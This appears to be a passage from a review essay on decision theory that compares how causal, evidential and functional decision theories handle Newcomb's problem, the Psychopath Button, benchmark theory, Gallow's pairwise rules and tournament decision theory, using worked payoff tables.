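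The benchmark also shows how good the permitted policies tend to be. Among the problems that Tewolde and colleagues highlight, the faster algorithms reached the best value whenever the solver finished. But in one random problem with about 24,000 situations, the solver had found a policy worth 0.72 before it ran out of time, while the faster algorithms typically reached only 0.66 to 0.68. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed an example in which all the fast methods reach a permitted policy that is arbitrarily far below the best. An agent who checks only whether she has a causal reason to deviate may therefore do well in practice, but she is not guaranteed to.

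### Which predictors simulate

Neal accepts the causal argument for one-boxing, but only when the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts. Against a predictor who could exist today, such as one who sorts people into categories, he thinks the agent should take both boxes. He argues for this by moving from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem in small steps.

In the first step, everyone enjoys smoking and knows the facts, and the lesion works by influencing which decision rule people follow. The agent has no unusual craving that could indicate she has the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend that she not smoke. It also seems to recommend that she pay for a test, although she would smoke whatever the result. Neal finds this clearly irrational and thinks she should smoke for the same reason as in the original case.

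In an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes one forecast for everybody, based on what most people do, and tells participants only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. Someone who regards herself as typical will then take her own choice as evidence about the majority, so EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But either everyone finds a million dollars in box B or nobody does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. The argument from riches therefore doesn't support one-boxing here.

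Finally, Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor might use church membership, library records or restaurant bills. The agent can't list all the ways her background might have shaped both her reasoning and the forecast. But Neal argues that if she knew the details, she would see that she should take both boxes, and that since this is true whatever the details are, she should take both without knowing them. Arif Ahmed, who has also defended EDT, rejects this kind of inference because her choice is evidence about the box before she learns the details but not afterwards, so the right choice can differ between the two cases.

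Neal's sequence is persuasive about the impersonal case, where one-boxers can't identify any advantage they gained. It is less decisive about individual forecasts, because one-boxers leave richer on average in that case. It also usefully challenges an EDT agent to say at which step her advice should start to differ from CDT's.

When the predictor does run a simulation, Neal calculates the same gain of $499,500 for each instance of the agent. There are two instances, so the total is $999,000, the full difference between one-boxing and two-boxing with a perfect predictor. As in the Bomb case, the simulated agent must care about the real one. If she were indifferent, CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's and who can't rule out being that person.

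He and Cooper and colleagues therefore use the same reasoning but apply it to different predictors. Cooper and colleagues allow the agent to identify with any process whose behaviour she expects to vary with hers, whether or not it is conscious, while he requires a conscious simulation that she can't distinguish from herself. His requirement gives her a better reason to believe she might be the simulation, but under it CDT still two-boxes against every other kind of predictor, however accurate.

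Neal also raises an objection like MacAskill's, that FDT can't use the argument from riches if it recommends two-boxing against predictors who use categories. If it recommends one-boxing, the agent must imagine that her choice changes what earlier participants did, which he calls extravagant. FDT's defenders accept two-boxing in such cases, as they do with the predictor who looks only at eye colour. FDT and Neal's version of CDT then agree about categories, smoking and simulations, and he concludes that FDT is unnecessary.

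FDT and CDT still differ on predictors that model an agent accurately without simulating a conscious mind. Neal says it is hard to know whether any such predictors exist for humans. They clearly can exist for computer programs, because FairBot predicts its opponent by finding a proof about the opponent's code, and the proof contains no simulated mind that could wonder whether it is the real player. FDT can treat such a forecast as depending on the agent's decision function, but CDT can't use the simulation argument, because there is no simulation that the agent might be.

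FDT and CDT with uncertainty about which copy one is recommend different choices in the twin prisoner's dilemma, even when the copies are conscious. An FDT agent cooperates, but a CDT agent who cares only about her own money does better by defecting whichever twin she is, so being unsure which one she is gives her no reason to cooperate.

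## Averages and pairwise comparisons in causal decision theory

Circles and reversals also arise for an agent who has no copies and knows who she is. Causal decision theorists found them in cases where choosing an act is evidence about how much good it will do. The earlier rules average over the people the agent might be, while the causal theories in this section average over her options or compare them in pairs.

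Andy Egan's Psychopath Button case (2007) shows why some causal theorists wanted a new theory. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would welcome their deaths unless she is a psychopath herself, and she is almost certain that only a psychopath would press the button.

| | She is a psychopath | She is not |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

If p is her probability of being a psychopath, pressing is worth 10 − 100p under CDT, so CDT recommends pressing whenever p is below 0.1. But p stays that low only while she expects not to press. Once she decides to press, she should conclude that she is about to kill herself. EDT recommends not pressing, which seems right to many people, but an agent who adopts EDT for this reason must also take one box in Newcomb's problem.

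### Benchmark theory

Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, tries to avoid both results. The title refers to the wizard Gandalf's remark in Tolkien that people can only decide what to do with the time they are given. Wedgwood takes this to mean that an agent need not care whether she is in a fortunate state or an unfortunate one, since she can't affect that. What matters is how her options compare within the state she is in. Benchmark theory scores an act by

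W(a) = Σ P(s | a) × (u(a, s) − b(s))

Here P(s | a) is the probability of state s given that she chooses a, as in EDT. The benchmark b(s) is the average payoff of all the options in s. The best act is the one whose payoff she can expect to exceed the benchmark by the most, or fall short of it by the least.

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays $500 more than the benchmark in either state and taking one pays $500 less, so the agent takes both. In the Psychopath Button case, the benchmark is −45 if she is a psychopath and 5 if she is not. If her choice settles which state she is in, pressing scores −45 and not pressing scores −5, so she doesn't press. When her choice is no evidence about the state, the formula subtracts the same total from every option, so it ranks them as CDT does.

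### How a poor option shifts the average

Schwarz's *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* raises a problem for the theory by adding a third option, X, to the Psychopath Button case. X is worse than the other two options in both states, and choosing it gives the agent no evidence about which state she is in. The differences from the benchmark are in brackets.

| | She is a psychopath | She is not | Score |
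|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 (+10) | 10 (+10) | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 (+100) | 0 (0) | 0 |
| X | −210 (−110) | −10 (−10) | Between −110 and −10 |
| Benchmark | −100 | 0 | |

She now presses, even though what pressing would do to her has not changed. X lowers the benchmark by 55 in the state where she is a psychopath, but by only 5 in the other. Pressing gets the larger adjustment because she is almost certainly a psychopath if she presses.

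Wedgwood had noticed that bad options could reverse a choice. Everyone has many terrible options, such as giving all their money to the politician they most despise. If enough of these are about equally bad in every state, they lower all the benchmarks to nearly the same level. The theory then subtracts nearly the same number from every option, and its ranking of the sensible options approaches EDT's.

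Wedgwood suggests removing dominated options, and options the agent is virtually certain she won't choose, before calculating the benchmark. Schwarz replies that the agent in the example may not be certain she will avoid X, and that a good theory should show why dominated options are bad instead of deleting them first. Benchmark theory sometimes favours dominated options. Suppose an agent can press a red button, a green button or neither, and is confident that her twin will do the same.

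| | Twin: red | Twin: green | Twin: neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $5 | $30 | $200 | −35 |
| Green | $55 | $0 | $40 | −30 |
| Neither | $60 | $60 | $60 | −40 |

Pressing green has the highest score, although an agent would get more by pressing neither button, whatever her twin does. If she follows the score, she expects to get nothing when she could have had a guaranteed $60.

Removing dominated options also has odd effects in a case that Wedgwood uses for another purpose. Box A pays $0 in the first of two states and $900 in the second, box B pays $2,000 and $0, and box C pays $0 and $1,800. Choosing A or B makes the second state 90% likely, and choosing C makes the first 90% likely. Taken in pairs, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With all three boxes in the benchmark, A scores about −67, C scores −510 and B scores about −677. But C is never worse than A and is sometimes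 better, so Wedgwood's rule deletes A. B then beats C, by −710 to −810, so the agent takes B even though it scored lowest when all three boxes were included.

Wedgwood rejects the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so this reversal alone would not trouble him. He argues that an agent with two options is in a different situation from an agent with three, and that she needs a ranking only for the situation she is in. This position is consistent, but it fits badly with his view that dreadful options should make no difference. In *A critique of benchmark theory*, Bassett (2015) argues that the theory is committed to both accepting and rejecting the independence principle, and that Wedgwood gives no good reason for excluding dominated options.

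### Paying to change boxes

Circles can arise without benchmarks. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow derives one from a principle that most causal theorists accept: if one of two options would have the higher causal expected utility whichever the agent chose, she should choose it. In the example, the agent must take one of three boxes that a predictor has already filled. Whichever box she takes, there is an 80% chance that the predictor forecast that choice and a 10% chance for each of the other two boxes. A negative figure is an amount she must pay.

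| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Suppose C is unavailable, and let a be her probability of taking A. Taking A is worth 70a − 70 dollars and taking B is worth 70a dollars, so B is worth $70 more however she expects to choose. In the same way, C beats B and A beats C.

Now suppose an assistant will collect the box for her, and the forecast concerns the box the assistant finally takes. She names A. The assistant offers to take B instead for $60, and says that C is no longer available. The apparent gain is $70, so she pays. She would also have paid to switch to C if she had named B, and to A if she had named C. She can know all this in advance and still pay. The box she ends up with is worth $0 on average, so she loses an average of $60 each time. She could have had the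 same box for nothing by naming it first and refusing to switch.

Lewis answers the argument from riches by saying that two-boxers never had a chance at the million. This reply doesn't work here, because someone who refused to pay would do better with exactly the same boxes in front of her.

Gallow's first defense of the causal theorist concerns consistency. If she may choose a box from all three, she must reject it in some pair, which seems to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Gallow replies that the principle applies only when the smaller decision is a subdecision of the larger one. The payoffs and conditional probabilities must match, and the extra options must not form a circle of pairwise preferences with the original ones. C is not irrelevant, because A beats C and C beats B, which gives the agent a new reason to prefer A to B.

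This does not excuse every violation. Suppose boxes F and F* each hold $50 if the predictor forecast either of them, and box G holds $60 if it forecast G. The boxes are otherwise empty, and the predictor is right 80% of the time. If an agent starts out equally likely to take any of the three boxes, she values F at $30 and G at $24. Without F*, she values F at $25 and G at $30. No circle arises, so F* counts as irrelevant under Gallow's test, and ordinary CDT still violates the principle.

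Second, he accepts the $60 loss and compares it to a tragedy of the commons, in which people who each act rationally ruin a shared resource. The agent who names a box can't bind the later self who hears the assistant's offer, so the two behave like separate people who fail to coordinate. An agent who can bind herself avoids the loss. This is a reasonable defence of each choice, but redefining subdecisions doesn't stop an agent who can't bind herself from losing the money.

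### Dropping the weakest preference

In an earlier paper, Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, gives a rule for choosing from the whole menu. It starts by comparing options in pairs. Write U(b | a) for the expected payoff of b, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have after choosing a. The strength of her reason to prefer a to b is

N(a, b) = [U(a | a) − U(b | a)] − [U(b | b) − U(a | b)]

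The first bracket is how much better she would expect a to be than b if she chose a. The second is how much better she would expect b to be than a if she chose b. With only two options, this agrees with benchmark theory.

She then goes through these preferences from strongest to weakest, dropping any that would form a cycle with those she has kept. In Gallow's example, a predictor that is right 80% of the time puts $150 in box P if it predicted Q, $100 in Q if it predicted R, and $50 in R if it predicted P. Her preference for P over Q has strength 115, Q over R has 80, and R over P has 15. She keeps the first two, drops the third and takes P. If preferences are equally strong, she considers the reasonable ways of ordering them and may choose any option that comes first under at least one ordering. All three boxes are therefore permissible in the assistant's case.

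The final ranking is never cyclic and doesn't depend on how likely she thinks she is to choose each option. An option that beats every other option in pairwise comparisons ranks first on the full menu, and one that loses to every other ranks last. Adding a duplicate option, as F* duplicates F, never changes how she ranks the rest. CDT lacks these last two guarantees if she always starts by giving her options equal probabilities. The rule also satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives if we use Gallow's test to decide which alternatives are irrelevant.

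The tradeoff is that the rule sometimes selects a dominated option. Suppose an agent can point to a black box or a white one, and a predictor has put $100 in the box it expects her not to choose. Its predictions are always correct when she uses her left hand but only half the time when she uses her right, and using her right hand costs a few cents. Wherever the money is, pointing to a given box with her left hand pays slightly more than pointing to the same box with her right. Yet she can expect nothing if she uses her left hand and about $50 if she uses her right. The rule recommends the right hand. Gallow thinks this is correct and that the case counts against the dominance principle. Many causal theorists will find this hard to accept, since dominance was their main argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

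### Tournaments between options

Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* uses the same pairwise contests but doesn't turn them into a ranking. The permissible options are the smallest group whose members each beat every option outside it. If one option beats all the others, only that option is permissible. If the leading options beat one another in a cycle, all of them are permissible. Podgorski uses this rule, called the top cycle, as an illustration and leaves open whether another rule would be better.

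Suppose a perfect predictor has filled three crates as follows:

| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take B | $1,001 | $0 | $0 |
| Take C | $0 | $1 | $0 |

B beats A by $1, C beats B by $1, and A beats C by $1,000. The top cycle rule ignores the size of each victory, so it permits any crate. Gallow's rule keeps the preference for A over C because it is by far the strongest, so it permits A or B but not C. Ignoring the size of each victory seems a weakness here, because an agent who takes C can be sure of leaving with nothing.

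Podgorski gives up part of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If A and B were the only crates, A would be impermissible, but adding C makes A permissible. But an impermissible option never changes which others are permissible, so Schwarz's X can't make the agent press the button. A dominated option is never required, and it is permissible only if the option that dominates it is too.

Podgorski also doesn't assign each option a single score, and proves that this is hard to avoid. Suppose each option has a score built from the values U(b | a), and whether A outscores B depends only on the four values involving A and B. Now add an option C that is interchangeable with A when the two are compared, so their scores must be equal. B must then compare with A exactly as it compares with C, even if U(A | B) differs from U(C | B) and U(B | A) from U(B | C). The ranking of A and B can therefore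 depend only on U(A | A) and U(B | B), which are the values EDT assigns.

### How far the parallel with people goes

Wedgwood compares CDT to utilitarianism with a fixed population. Each state corresponds to a group of people, and the state's probability corresponds to the group's share of the population. EDT is more like utilitarianism with a population that depends on the act, because EDT's probabilities differ from one act to another. The comparison can be extended to the averaging rules.

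| Averaging over people | Counterpart for one agent | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Individual averages | EDT | The weights come only from the option being scored |
| Pairwise averages | Contests between two options | Rankings can go in a circle |
| Overall averages | Benchmark theory | An unused option can reverse a choice |
| Fixed class | Fixed probabilities for the states | Neither fault |

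The faults arise under similar conditions. The first three rules for people can disagree only when who faces the decision depends on what the agent chooses. EDT, pairwise contests and benchmark theory can rank two options differently from CDT only when the agent's act is evidence about the state.

The circles also arise for similar reasons. If the predictor in the assistant's case never made a mistake, the comparison between A and B would use only the two states in which the predictor forecast A or B, and B is $100 better in each. The comparison would leave out the third state, where A is $200 better. Giving all three states equal weight would produce a tie, just as counting the omitted person did in the four-person circle.

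The parallel is weaker for unused options. With overall averages, the addition is a person, such as person 3 in the Catastrophe Button case, whose outcome may matter to someone. Adding X to the Psychopath Button case adds no person and only changes the benchmark. Gallow's defence also would not excuse the reversal under overall averages, because the button does not form a cycle with the other two options.

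The probabilities of the states given an act always add up to one, whereas a reference class of people can have any number of members or none. Benchmark theory therefore doesn't need a score for an empty class or a value for never existing.

Gallow's rule is hard to apply to people because the classes vary in size. In the milder red-room case, using pairwise averages, A is preferred to B by 50, B to Z by 5.5 and Z to A by 3.9. Dropping the weakest preference, Z over A, leaves A first. But the first comparison covers one person, and the other two cover 100 each. Measured by total welfare, the margins are 50, 550 and 390, so the agent drops the preference for A over B instead, and B comes first. She would have to choose between averages and totals before using the rule.

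Podgorski separates two ways an evaluation can depend on a decision. The decision can determine what the agent will care about, as when a parent chooses which of two children to adopt, or it can only give evidence about something already settled, as when an agent chooses a box whose contents are fixed. Podgorski hopes tournaments will help with both. Cases with copies don't fit neatly into either category, because a forecast usually determines who is in the agent's position. FDT and CDT disagree about whether that forecast depends on her choice.

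Fixing the weights is also harder for a causal theorist than for someone averaging over people, who can write down a list of weights. CDT uses one set of probabilities for all the options on a menu, but those probabilities depend partly on what the agent expects to do, and therefore on which options she has. This is why adding F* changed her choice between F and G. EDT and UDT can both avoid this, but agents who follow either theory take one box in the standard Newcomb problem.
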